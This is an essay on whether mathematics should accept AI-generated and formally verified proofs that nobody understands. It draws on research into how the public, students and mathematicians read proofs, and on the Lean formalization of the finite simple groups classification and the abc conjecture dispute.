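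*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, proposes that universities give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the sort of credit they have given to proofs of open problems. Grant Sanderson, who makes the popular 3Blue1Brown videos about mathematics, uses the term for any work that mainly answers the question "how would you think of that?", even if only experts can follow it.

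A proof usually starts with its definitions, while a motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves. The explanation can also start with a slightly wrong idea, and it should show why the theorem was worth stating. A motivated explanation of McKay's theorem, for instance, would start from the multiplication table and reach his puzzling lists only at the end.

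Sanderson admits that nobody can check a motivated explanation as definitively as a proof, and that there will never be an equivalent of Lean for such explanations. He thinks a reader can still go through one and ask whether it is clear where each new idea comes from. Hamami and Morris would call this testing whether the reader can see why a sensible person would make each choice in the plan. This test seems practical enough for a referee, though two referees with different backgrounds might well disagree.

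Mathematicians already write such explanations, but doing so often sets their careers back somewhat. Sanderson quotes Timothy Gowers on *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a large reference book on which Gowers spent about half his working time for some five years. Gowers said that winning a Fields Medal had made him feel freer to take on that sort of project.

### Whether a proof has to be correct to be valuable

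James Weatherall, a philosopher, and Jesse Wolfson, a mathematician, go further than Tao in separating correctness from value. They argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have "epistemic value", meaning that it does the jobs mathematicians want a proof to do. They count a proof as formally correct if somebody could translate it into a formal proof.

Weatherall and Wolfson's case that correctness is not sufficient is mostly familiar. A correct proof may establish something that interests nobody, as a Lean proof that 17 + 18 = 35 would, or something interesting without helping anyone understand it. They write that a proof no human mathematician can understand doesn't contribute to the activity mathematicians are engaged in, and they call AI-generated text "essentially sterile" until a mathematician engages with it. An anonymous reviewer objected that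 a well-written AI proof of a hard conjecture would surely be worth more than the work of a lone genius who never shared it. Weatherall and Wolfson agreed that mathematics is a group activity, but answered that the AI proof would have value only by stimulating that activity among people.

The Riemann proof is a difficult case for Weatherall and Wolfson because it turned hundreds of conditional results into theorems at once, before anyone had learned much from it. They do allow that merely knowing whether a theorem is true can help prove other things. Mathematicians could rely on the theorem only because it had a proof, which weakens the possible reply that this usefulness belongs to the theorem and not to its proof. It would be more accurate to say that a proof nobody understands serves one purpose very well, establishing that the theorem is true, but fails to serve the other purposes of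 a proof.

The claim that correctness isn't necessary sounds more startling. The main example is Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* (1895), which founded the field now called algebraic topology and was full of mistakes. Poincaré asserted that any three-dimensional space that passed a certain test had to be a sphere. He later found a space that passed the test but wasn't a sphere, so he asked whether a stricter test would work. That question became the Poincaré conjecture. Work on it and related problems has led to four Fields Medals, including one that Grigori Perelman turned down along with a million-dollar prize.

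Weatherall and Wolfson acknowledge that hardly anyone would call Poincaré's false assertion a proof, and they accept that mathematicians ultimately need correct arguments to be justified in believing a theorem. Their remaining claim is that failed attempts can teach people as much as successful ones, so much of the value lies in looking for a proof. That is true, but it's weaker than the slogan, and it gives no reason to accept a theorem without a correct proof or to doubt one that Lean has verified.

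Jeremy Avigad's work suggests that valuing understanding is compatible with a formal standard of correctness. Weatherall and Wolfson treat him as one of the most prominent defenders of the view they attack, that an ordinary proof is correct if somebody could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Avigad (2026) also writes, in *Mathematical Understanding*, that people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding. The first view is about when a proof is correct, and the second is about what people want from mathematics.

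### Priority, and the case against waiting

Marcus Zibrowius, a mathematician in Düsseldorf, doesn't believe that his colleagues value understanding as much as they say. In *Disgusted by AI?*, Zibrowius (2026) calls the idea a "feel-good fairy-tale". He argues that mathematicians have always valued the first proof of a new theorem above everything else, and that AI companies are following the standards mathematicians set. Being the first to prove a theorem can get someone a job, which explaining a proof doesn't do, and few people apply for grants to make an old theorem easier to understand. He mentions an eminent mathematician who worked through the summer holidays to publish a construction from an AI model, for fear that somebody else would ask the model the same question. He also notes that even the Leiden Declaration includes credit for discovery among its values.

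This argument is convincing about what mathematicians reward, and Thurston and Bessis would agree with most of it, but it is less convincing about what mathematicians want. *Re-proving theorems, and the trouble with incorrect proofs of true statements* (2013) points out that they often look for new proofs of theorems they already have, which they would have little reason to do if they cared only about being first. Zibrowius himself ends by suggesting that the priorities may have been wrong. If so, his complaint is a reason to change what the profession rewards, as Sanderson proposes, rather than to stop caring about understanding.

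A more practical objection is that a theorem can be useful as soon as people know it is true, so nobody should have to wait for an explanation. Hadari and Koberda report that some of the most enthusiastic responses to OpenAI's October release welcomed just having so many new results. If Alpöge had kept his code private until he could give an expert-level talk, hundreds of theorems might have stayed conditional for years, and Luke Sernau and Rubinstein would have had nothing to simplify or explain. Tao's rule would therefore do harm if it applied to posting proofs online, but it is much easier to defend for journals, because people can use a theorem while its authors work on the paper.

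Still, releasing a result without an explanation can cause problems. Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk, and never wrote it up. He had hoped a young mathematician would do so, but now thinks that claiming the result removed the incentive. The Riemann proof has not been neglected in this way, with thousands of edits and several expositions in its first two weeks, but few problems are as famous. On a website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős, Tao found dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number of them, no expert had volunteered to check the proof and vouch for it, and some of the submitters said they weren't qualified to do so.

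## How much human mathematics is already opaque, and to whom

When a mathematician says that "we" understand the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that "we" excludes almost everybody, including most mathematicians. Very few people can follow human proofs, and how few depends on which group is being considered and on what "understand" means. Critics who compare machine proofs with human ones tend to assume that people in general can follow the human ones.

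### The public

The best figures on the public's numeracy come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which tested adults aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023. *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* sorts them into six numeracy levels.

| Level | Share of adults | What adults at this level can do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 8.6% | Solve one-step problems with whole numbers in familiar settings |
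| 1 | 16.3% | Use whole numbers, decimals and common fractions in one or two steps |
| 2 | 30.6% | Carry out calculations with several steps and evaluate simple claims |
| 3 | 30.6% | Decide how to use less explicit information, with several conditions to satisfy |
| 4 | 12.2% | Devise solutions to multi-step problems in unfamiliar settings |
| 5 | 1.7% | Reason critically about complex and formal mathematical information |

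These are averages. In Japan, 10 per cent of adults are at Level 1 or below, and in Chile 56 per cent are.

None of the levels involves reading a proof. Even the examples for Level 5 are about statistics and graphs, such as judging whether a set of data can refute a claim. So we can only guess how many adults could follow the colouring proof about dominoes on a chessboard. The proof has two steps, and the reader has to keep two counts in mind. That sounds most like Level 3, which just under 45 per cent of adults reach or exceed. More might be able to follow the proof if someone explained it to them.

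Fewer people might be able to follow a proof from a printed page, because that also requires reading. In *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, the OECD reports that 31 per cent of adults have low skills in literacy or numeracy. They typically struggle to find one explicitly stated fact in a short text, or to calculate with whole numbers and common measures.

Most adults can't follow a single step of a proof in research mathematics, and they usually can't understand what the theorem says either. The four-colour theorem became famous partly because most people can understand its statement. Anyone who asks for proofs that "humans" can understand must therefore mean some trained group, and the standard depends greatly on which group they mean.

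### Students

Most school students can't reliably write proofs after a year of learning how. For *How Well Do Students Write Geometry Proofs?* (1985), Sharon Senk tested 1,520 students in 74 American classes towards the end of a geometry course. They had to fill in the missing parts of some proofs and write others from scratch. About 30 per cent reached mastery, which Senk defined as a score of 75 per cent on proofs like those in their textbooks. Roughly a quarter could hardly write a proof at all.

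Senk's test is demanding because writing a proof is harder than reading one. For *A Study of Proof Conceptions in Algebra* (2000), Lulu Healy and Celia Hoyles gave an easier task to 2,459 high-attaining students aged 14 and 15 in England and Wales. The students saw several arguments for the same statement, such as that the sum of two even numbers is always even. An argument might try some examples, explain the reason in words, or use algebra, as in 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Each student picked the argument closest to her own approach, and then the one she thought her teacher would mark highest.

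The two choices often differed. Students expected algebra to earn the marks, but for themselves they preferred arguments they found convincing and explanatory, which were rarely algebraic. When they wrote their own proofs, most tried examples, although most also knew that examples weren't enough. The students who did best wrote in everyday language. So a line of school algebra that is transparent to a mathematician can fail to explain anything to a bright fifteen-year-old, who may still believe that a real proof looks like this.

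University students do better, but less than one might hope. Annie and John Selden interviewed eight American undergraduates, most of them future mathematicians or mathematics teachers, for *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003). They showed the undergraduates four student-written arguments that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n, and only one of the four was a proof.

The claim, that if n² is a multiple of 3 then so is n, isn't difficult to prove. If n is not a multiple of 3, it has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2. Its square is then 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 or 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1, and neither is a multiple of 3. One of the faulty arguments started from n = 3m and derived that n² is a multiple of 3. Each line of the calculation is correct, but it proves the converse of the claim.

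On first reading, the students judged the arguments correctly 46 per cent of the time, about what they would have got by guessing. By the end of the interviews, after rereading the arguments and answering questions about them, they were right 81 per cent of the time. Nobody had taught them any mathematics in between. They could follow the steps all along but had not asked whether the steps proved what they were supposed to prove. Eight students are too few to say much about undergraduates in general.

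Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock found a likely reason in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012). They recorded the eye movements of 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians as they judged short arguments, including the Seldens' four. The students spent a larger share of their time looking at formulas. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, apparently to work out why each line followed from the one before. Proofs rarely include these reasons, so a reader who looks mainly at the symbols misses much of the argument.

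The mathematicians didn't always agree about which arguments were valid, even though they were only a few lines long and used elementary mathematics. Some of the disagreement was probably about how much an author may leave out.

### What mathematicians do when they read a proof

Mathematicians can check proofs line by line, but they say they often read for other purposes. Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos interviewed nine of them for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2011) and identified three ways of reading. A mathematician may go through the proof line by line, break it into large blocks and ask what each one is for without checking how it works inside, or rely on other competent people having read it.

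They followed this up in 2014 with a survey of 118 mathematicians at leading American departments. Most said they commonly read published proofs for insight, such as a method they could use in their own work, and not to check that the proofs were correct. They also said they considered the reputation of the author and the journal, and tried out difficult steps on particular examples. They paid more attention to correctness when refereeing a paper.

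Interviews and surveys record only what people believe they do. Some mathematicians say they skim a proof for its overall shape before reading it in detail, but Inglis and Alcock saw no sign of this in their eye-movement recordings. Weber and Mejia-Ramos replied in 2013 that Inglis and Alcock had defined skimming poorly, and that the same recordings did show it under a better definition. Inglis and Alcock weren't persuaded. The disagreement doesn't affect the survey's main finding, because the recordings came from people asked to judge whether an argument was valid, not from people reading a colleague's paper for ideas.

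Readers who take a published proof partly on trust rely heavily on its referees. For *On the Nature and Role of Peer Review in Mathematics* (2017), Line Edslev Andersen interviewed mathematicians about how they referee. They said they concentrated on the parts where they suspected an error and compared the results with what they already knew, more than they worked through every line. In *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen adds that authors leave out steps on purpose and that referees accept many of these gaps, provided that a reader in the field could fill them. A proof that specialists can follow may therefore have gaps that other readers can't fill.

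Christian Geist, Benedikt Löwe and Bart Van Kerkhove argue in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (2010) that mathematicians feel entitled to rely on testimony because they assume somebody has checked the proof. But when the three looked at what journal editors expect from referees, they found that not all editors expect a referee to check every proof in detail. Peer review therefore provides some testimony that a proof is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked it completely.

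The Simons Foundation reports that, in practice, mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. They seem to have little alternative. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson published a 255-page proof that a certain kind of group must have an even number of elements. A mathematician can cite it in one line, but even a good one would need months to work through it, and would then have to work through the proofs of the other theorems she needed.

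Specialisation makes the problem worse. The Mathematics Subject Classification, which mathematicians use to label their papers, had 63 broad fields in its 2020 edition, divided into 529 areas and then into 6,022 topics. The Riemann hypothesis (11M26) and the finite simple groups (20D05) each have a code. The index doesn't measure how many readers a given paper has, and a good mathematician may know dozens of topics well, but nobody knows thousands. *The Mathematical Experience* (1981), by Philip Davis and Reuben Hersh, satirises an "ideal mathematician" whose subject interests a few dozen colleagues, or a few hundred at most, and mathematicians seem to have found the portrait funny because it was close to the truth.

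### The classification of finite simple groups

The extreme case is a theorem whose proof, as far as anyone knows, no single person has ever read from beginning to end.

Finite groups describe symmetry. A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, and doing one after another always gives one of the 24. Much as 24 breaks down into the primes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3, this group breaks down into three smaller groups with two elements each and one with three. A group that can't be broken down is called simple. The classification lists all the finite simple groups: the cyclic groups with a prime number of elements, the alternating groups on five or more symbols, sixteen infinite families "of Lie type", and the 26 sporadic groups. Axiom calls it a periodic table of finite symmetry in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

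Part of the work was finding the sporadic groups. Émile Mathieu discovered the first five in the 1860s and 1870s, and nobody found another until Zvonimir Janko did in 1965. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess independently predicted it in 1973, and Griess constructed it in 1980 from a 196,884-dimensional algebra.

Proving that there are no others was a much bigger job. In 1954 Richard Brauer proposed starting by identifying a simple group from the centralizer of one of its involutions. An involution is an element, other than the identity, that gives the identity when multiplied by itself. Its centralizer is the set of elements that give the same result whether they multiply it on the left or the right. This set is a smaller group and easier to study. Together with K. A. Fowler, Brauer showed that only finitely many simple groups can share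 a given centralizer.

This only helps if the group has an involution. The case p = 2 of McKay's theorem guarantees one in every group with an even number of elements, because the identity can't be the only solution of x² = 1. Feit and Thompson took 255 pages to prove that every finite simple group, apart from the cyclic ones, has an even number of elements. Group theorists could then go through the possible centralizers case by case, which took about a hundred of them another twenty years or so.

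The exact length of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups is uncertain. Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* gave 15,000 pages in 1985, and Axiom gives the same figure, spread across more than 500 articles. A 2015 Scientific American article noted that some people put the total closer to 10,000.

Daniel Gorenstein, who had organised much of the work, announced in 1983 that the classification was complete. But one large case, the "quasithin" groups, rested on a long manuscript that Geoffrey Mason had neither finished nor published. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese account of the history, dates the repair to 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap with a proof of 1,221 pages. For 21 years, mathematicians cited a theorem that had no complete proof. Most of them did not know about the gap, and most of the specialists who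 did expected it to be closed. Aschbacher wrote in 2004 that the classification could, for the moment, be regarded as a theorem.

Volker Remmert and Rebecca Waldecker's history, *Big mathematics*, treats the classification as a case study in how trust and consensus work in a project that spans generations and countries. Mathematicians relied on trust among colleagues while they were writing the proof, but trust was less effective for passing the proof on to others.

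By 2015 the people who understood the proof were growing old. Few young mathematicians were learning it, because the theorem was considered proved and reading the proof earned little credit. Scientific American described ageing experts racing to save the proof before they died. Four of them, Aschbacher, Smith, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, had written a 350-page overview. Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon had also begun rewriting the whole proof in one place, but Gorenstein died in 1992, before the first volume came out. Thomas (2015), in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, found Lyons and Solomon still only part of the way through, and by 2023 they had published ten volumes without finishing.

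AI systems reached the end before they did. A team led from Tsinghua University began formalizing the proof from its foundations in January 2026. The science journalist Han Yangmei reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (2026) that by August it had formal proofs of four basic theorems, including Feit and Thompson's, in more than 994,000 lines of code. The last of the four needed 30,298 statements, and the longest chain of statements, each relying on the one before, had 458 links. Such long chains make the proof hard for an outsider to enter, because a reader who starts at a theorem and asks why it is true may have to repeat the question 458 times. The system also had to reconcile two classic sources that defined the same thing differently, which experienced readers had presumably been doing in their heads.

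On 26 October, Axiom released a formal proof of the entire classification, which its staff had produced by directing dozens of AI agents for 24 days. The proof has 43.1 million lines, about two and a half times as many as the first version of the Riemann proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formal proof follows the original proof and not the rewrite, and they list 715 papers and books behind it. Printed at forty lines to a page, the code would fill more than a million pages, about seventy times as many as the original proof.

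The agents found many mistakes in the published proof. Axiom describes most as minor: misprints, errors in tables, and conditions an author forgot to state. Thirty-four were more serious departures from the published record, which the team had to resolve before it could complete the proof.

The worst error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which lists the possible groups when the centralizer of some involution contains a certain kind of subgroup with an odd number of elements. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that a key claim in John Walter's 1986 proof is false, with PSL₂(49), a group of 58,800 elements, as a counterexample. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though its proof was wrong.

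The repair bears directly on the fear of 2015. According to Huxiu, Axiom's team worked it out with Lyons and Solomon, and it is a new theorem, "preservation of simple tops", that builds on Solomon's 1976 work. Forty years after the mistake, two of the people who understood the original proof were still available to help fix it. In another twenty years they probably wouldn't have been. An AI system might well have managed without them, but nobody has tested that.

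With the computer-checked version, mathematicians would still know that the list is complete even if all the experts died. But the experts' understanding of the subject could be lost, because nobody will learn it from a million pages of Lean.

No one could survey the whole human proof in any ordinary sense, but a mathematician could read the 350-page overview to see how the cases fitted together, and could look up any one of them. For each case there was, at least at some time, a person who had thought it through and could explain it, so the parts were opaque only to people outside a small circle. The arithmetic bound in the Riemann proof was more opaque to number theorists, because no one had thought through even its parts and could explain them.

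### The abc dispute

Specialists agreed about nearly everything in the classification of finite simple groups, and outsiders trusted them. But specialists disagree about Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which hardly anyone else can judge.

The abc conjecture is about sums a + b = c of whole numbers with no common factor. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so d = 210. Exceptions occur when the numbers contain high powers, as in 3 + 125 = 128, where d is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The conjecture is that big exceptions are rare, in the sense that for any ε greater than 0, only finitely many sums have c larger than d to the power 1 + ε. The most extreme known case is 2 + 3¹⁰ × 109 = 23⁵, where c is 6,436,343 and d is 15,042, so c is about d to the power 1.63.

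A strong version of this, in which c is always less than d², would make Fermat's Last Theorem almost easy. If xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where x, y and z have no common factor, then d is at most xyz, which is less than z³. So zⁿ would be less than z⁶, and n could be at most 5. Mathematicians had proved the theorem for exponents 3, 4 and 5 by 1825. Number theorists were therefore excited when Mochizuki, a highly regarded mathematician at Kyoto University, posted a proof in August 2012.

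Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture was unlike anything other mathematicians knew. It relied on "inter-universal Teichmüller theory" (IUT), which he had built over many years and largely alone, and his four papers take up more than 700 pages in print. Three months after he released them, O'Neil (2012) objected in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that he was responsible for convincing other mathematicians, and that there was no proof until he had done so. She complained that nobody could tell whether he was right, without claiming that he was wrong.

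In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, both leading experts in neighbouring areas, spent a week in Kyoto discussing Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture with him. They concluded that it breaks down at one step in the third paper, where Mochizuki deduces Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11. The corollary is an inequality that implies the abc conjecture.

The theory uses many copies of the same number line and converts between them. Converting a number through several copies and back to the first should leave it unchanged, just as changing pounds into dollars, dollars into euros and euros back into pounds should return the original sum (ignoring fees). Scholze and Stix argued, roughly, that the proof's conversions instead multiply numbers by a factor, and that correcting for this factor makes the inequality too weak to prove anything.

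Mochizuki answered that they had misunderstood him and had merged copies that he keeps apart. In 2021 his own institute's journal published the papers. He was its chief editor but took no part in handling them. Most number theorists outside his circle still treated the conjecture as open.

Joshi (2024), in *The status of the Scholze-Stix Report*, recalls that mathematicians tried seriously to understand Mochizuki's theory, but neither Mochizuki nor the experts around him could explain it satisfactorily, so people widely accepted the verdict of Scholze and Stix. Those who accepted it had rarely read the papers. Joshi is himself a party to the dispute. His *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) argues that Mochizuki never showed that the structures his proof needs exist in sufficient number, that Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that they can't, and that Joshi's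 own work supplies them. Neither Mochizuki nor Scholze has accepted this.

A formal proof would settle the matter, and two groups, one of them Mochizuki's, are trying to write one. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) presents Lean as a means of communication as well as verification, and offers "skeletal" code for the disputed step. The code shows how the parts are meant to connect, but it isn't a proof that Lean has accepted.

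The other group, Project LANA, says it is neutral. According to ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026), its mathematicians come from ZEN University in Japan and from Utrecht and Alberta. Some of them led the team that had earlier used Lean to check a difficult theorem of Scholze's at his request. The group began preparing in 2023.

LANA reported in July 2026 that it was suspending judgement. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarises the problem. To reach Corollary 3.12, Mochizuki calculates the size of a certain object in two ways and treats the two calculations as obviously equivalent. Many of the project's members can't see why they are equivalent, and say his papers don't explain it clearly. LANA says that the proof may have a gap, or that its own members may not yet understand the theory deeply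 enough.

In the blog post *Various and Sundry*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit (2026) concludes that LANA has found a precise gap exactly where Scholze and Stix said there was one, and that the journal's refereeing failed. A commenter on the post, Wolfgang Keller, quotes passages from LANA's report that complicate this. LANA agrees with Scholze and Stix that the loop of conversions they drew doesn't close up, and that correcting it would ruin the inequality. But on LANA's reading, the proof relies on a different compatibility condition rather than on that loop. This condition is "not manifestly false", but LANA can't prove it.

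Woit answers that this makes no practical difference, and he seems to be right about what mathematicians should do now. An argument with an unproved step isn't a proof yet, no matter whose diagram is right. But the distinction does matter for what might happen later, because the strategy can't work if Scholze and Stix's diagnosis is right, while somebody could still prove the missing condition if LANA's is.

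Woit calls his view a non-expert's opinion. He used to consult experts about the proof but stopped, largely because they had begun telling him that it was a waste of time. Few people have the background to judge the proof, and most of them have decided not to. *Eine neue Geometrie*, a feature in the German science magazine Spektrum, describes the effect of the conflict on anabelian geometry, the older, respectable field from which the theory grew. It reports that mathematicians in that field are now trying to stop the conflict from overshadowing their subject.

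Mochizuki's papers don't count as an opaque proof, because nobody outside his circle knows that they are correct. Their author says he understands every line, and they passed peer review and appeared in a journal. That is normally enough for mathematicians to believe a theorem they haven't checked. The Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis had none of this support when Alpöge released it, but within a day mathematicians trusted it more than Mochizuki's papers.

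The dispute also shows how much ordinary mathematical agreement depends on choosing whom to believe. Number theorists usually reject the proof on the word of Scholze and Stix or accept it on the word of Mochizuki and his colleagues. Neither choice is exactly unreasonable, but testimony works in mathematics because the people who have checked a proof nearly always agree. When they disagree, everyone else has very little basis for deciding who is right.

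### Who can understand what

The evidence is solid for adult numeracy, reasonable for school students, and thin for working mathematicians, where it consists mainly of interviews. The table gives a rough judgement for each audience.

| Audience | A short textbook proof | A typical research proof | The classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in general | Perhaps half could follow the simplest ones | Can't follow a step, and seldom understand the theorem | Can understand a comparison with the periodic table |
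| Mathematics undergraduates | Can follow the steps, but often misjudge whether they prove the claim | Can follow occasional steps | Can learn what the theorem says |
| Mathematicians in other fields | Understand it in all four senses | Can often grasp the plan, and take the details on trust | Know the statement and use it on testimony |
| Specialists | Understand it in all four senses | Can check it, explain it and reuse its ideas, if it is close to their own work | Know the plan and their own part of the proof, but not the whole |

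The examples at both ends of the table show that a reader can follow single steps without being able to survey the whole, or the reverse. The undergraduates in the Seldens' study could follow every line of a short argument and miss that it proved the wrong thing, while group theorists could see how 15,000 pages of proof fitted together without having checked most of the lines.

Whether a proof explains its result to a reader is harder to determine, because it depends on her taste as well as her training. The fifteen-year-olds who found words more convincing than algebra were not mistaken, and a mathematician might have the same preference for a proof in her own field.

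The last of the four senses, being able to rebuild a proof or use its idea elsewhere, is the rarest in every group. Most of Senk's students couldn't do it after a year of geometry. For large parts of the classification, only a handful of people could do it in 2015.

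## Whether existing opacity justifies accepting proofs nobody understands

If hardly anyone can follow human proofs, critics of machine proofs may be demanding something of machines that they never demanded of people. The charge of a double standard goes roughly like this:

1. Most people cannot follow most of the proofs that human mathematicians have written.
2. People accept the theorems all the same.
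3. So people don't treat being unable to follow a proof as a reason to reject it.
4. Critics reject a machine's proof because people cannot follow it.
5. So the critics are inconsistent.

Kevin Buzzard comes close to making this argument in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*. He says a paper may have 20 authors who each understand only their own part: "Nobody understands the whole thing. And that's fine." Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, sees no good reason to let a machine prove "Lemma 3.2" but not "Theorem A", and says that even five years ago, more new mathematics appeared each day than one person could absorb. But he also says that if an AI answered one of his questions and he couldn't see why the answer was true, the work wouldn't be done.

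Alexander Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* gives the clearest statement of the main premise for accepting proofs nobody can read: "mathematicians already accept, every day, results they have not checked". Gamburd grants this but argues that it doesn't justify accepting such proofs.

The argument that people already accept proofs they don't understand shifts the meaning of "people" from "most people" at the start to "anybody at all" by the end. Most airline passengers can't fly a plane, but they board because the pilot can. It doesn't follow that they should board a plane without a pilot. Such a plane might be safer, but the evidence for that would have to come from its own safety record.

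### From the public to everybody

Nearly all research mathematics is opaque to the general public, so anyone who rejects a machine's proof because the public can't understand it should, to be consistent, reject most human proofs too. Serious critics don't make this argument, though headlines about what "humans" can't understand sometimes come close to it.

Many human proofs are also opaque to most mathematicians. They cite Feit and Thompson's theorem without having read its 255-page proof, and few of them feel bad about it. A critic of machine-generated proofs can still be consistent by refusing to claim knowledge of either kind of result. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, says he believes Lean-verified claims but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't count himself as knowing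 OpenAI's results until he has studied them. If he says the same about Feit and Thompson's theorem, he avoids a double standard, but by that standard he knows very little mathematics.

Some proofs are too large for any single person to understand, though a group understands them piece by piece. *Big Math and the One-Brain Barrier* (2019) calls this limit the one-brain barrier and gives the classification of finite simple groups as an example. The classification is a real precedent, but a less reassuring one than Buzzard's remark suggests. In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell draw on the historian Alma Steingart's account of how group theorists accepted papers they couldn't follow. Paul Fong, who reviewed a 260-page paper from the project, admitted that he hadn't read or followed all the details. Daniel Gorenstein said that neither he nor the referee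 could follow one of John Walter's proofs.

Other mathematicians objected. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) quotes Jean-Pierre Serre, who wrote in 2004 that he had argued for years with group theorists who called the classification a theorem. His objection had merit, since they closed the gap in the quasithin case only that year. Buzzard once complained that the proof seemed to rely on papers "which cite papers which never appeared". His two remarks are consistent if he minds missing papers more than divided labour. But anyone who cites the classification as a precedent for accepting opaque proofs should also acknowledge these objections.

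The argument from existing opacity most needs a precedent for proofs that nobody understands, and human mathematics offers hardly any. Gamburd claims that for three centuries, apart from a handful of contested exceptions, every result certified as proved was understood by at least one mathematician. This is slightly overstated. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell allow that by 2004 some of the mathematicians who proved the classification of finite simple groups had died, perhaps leaving parts that no living group theorist understood. Nobody has worked through all the calculations in the proof of the four-colour theorem by hand. Still, the mathematicians who had died presumably understood their own parts of the classification, and Appel and Haken knew what each calculation was for.

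Neither was true of the arithmetic bound in the Riemann proof at the start of December 2026. Torres reports that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes had expected mathematicians to accept the proof before anyone understood it, and they did. That makes the proof the first clear case of its kind, so it can't serve as a precedent for its own acceptance.

The premises therefore show only that a person's own failure to follow a proof isn't a good reason to reject it when others can follow it. They don't show that a proof is acceptable when nobody understands it. It may still be acceptable, but the reason would be the kernel's check, which is equally reliable however many people have read Feit and Thompson. Hales and others who think a reliable check is enough can make their case without the charge of a double standard.

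### Promissory notes

Gamburd compares ordinary trust between mathematicians to a promissory note. Most people who rely on a proof never ask to see it, but it exists in a language that trained people can read, and someone can show it to them if they do ask. He compares a certified proof that nobody could ever read to an article of faith.

His comparison relies partly on the fact that somebody once understood each part of a human proof. Steingart borrows the word "uninvention" from research on nuclear weapons, where the worry is that much of the skill of making them exists only in their designers' heads and would disappear when they die. Similarly, once the last person who understood a proof is dead, her understanding no longer helps anybody follow or repair it. It is still evidence that a human mind can understand the argument. That evidence is worth having, since nobody had it for the whole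 of the Riemann proof, but it is only a reason to expect that the next reader will succeed.

A living author can answer questions about a proof and fix its errors. Live Science reports that a reviewer found a serious flaw in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Wiles spent another year repairing it. But authors can't always settle doubts about their own proofs. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that Peter Scholze pushed through to the end of a very convoluted proof because he doubted he could ever "rebuild this in my head again". Afterwards he wasn't certain it was right, and he approached Buzzard about checking it in Lean. Mochizuki has answered questions about his proof for years without convincing most number theorists.

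People can question AI systems too, as Rubinstein did for his unfinished guide to the Riemann proof. Idrissi regularly asks models to explain unfamiliar mathematics, but, like Tao, he finds their exposition poor. For now he is more suspicious of an AI's argument than of one from a colleague whose work he knows. He calls this an empirical matter, says evidence about particular systems could change his view, and adds that people need continuing scrutiny too. If he is right, human authors have the advantage of usually giving better answers, but that advantage could shrink quickly.

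The remaining difference is that a student can in principle come to understand a human result by herself. For the classification, reading the 15,000 pages would take her 12 years at five pages a day, 250 days a year. She would also find gaps. Michael Aschbacher, one of the project's leaders, has spoken of "well-known" theorems that group theorists never wrote down.

A Lean proof has no gaps, and anyone can trace each step back to the axioms. In this respect, there is a better case for accepting it before people understand it than there was for accepting the classification of finite simple groups in 1983, when its proof still had a gap.

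However, a reader who checks a proof in full may get only a list of correct steps. Groups are usually defined by several axioms, and William McCune found a single axiom equivalent to all of them. Gamburd, borrowing an example from the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, describes a thirty-line machine proof of this result in which a reader can't follow any two lines in a row. A student could verify every line and have no idea where the argument was going. *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) asks what would count as understanding a proof with more steps than anyone could trace in a lifetime, and McCune's example raises much the same question on a single page.

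It also matters whether anyone has checked. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured the Lean code for ten proofs that OpenAI had published by August. To check that the formal statements mean what they should, a person would need to read only 0.263 per cent of the code. But that part includes 218 terms that the code defines itself, and the reader must compare each with its standard meaning. According to OpenAI's own records, no human expert in the relevant fields had done so. A critic of human refereeing could make a similar complaint about Fong's 260 pages, though Fong had at least said publicly what he hadn't read.

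### Knowing a proof between them

Suppose a community accepts a theorem although no member has read the whole proof. Whether the community "knows" the result depends on what it is supposed to know.

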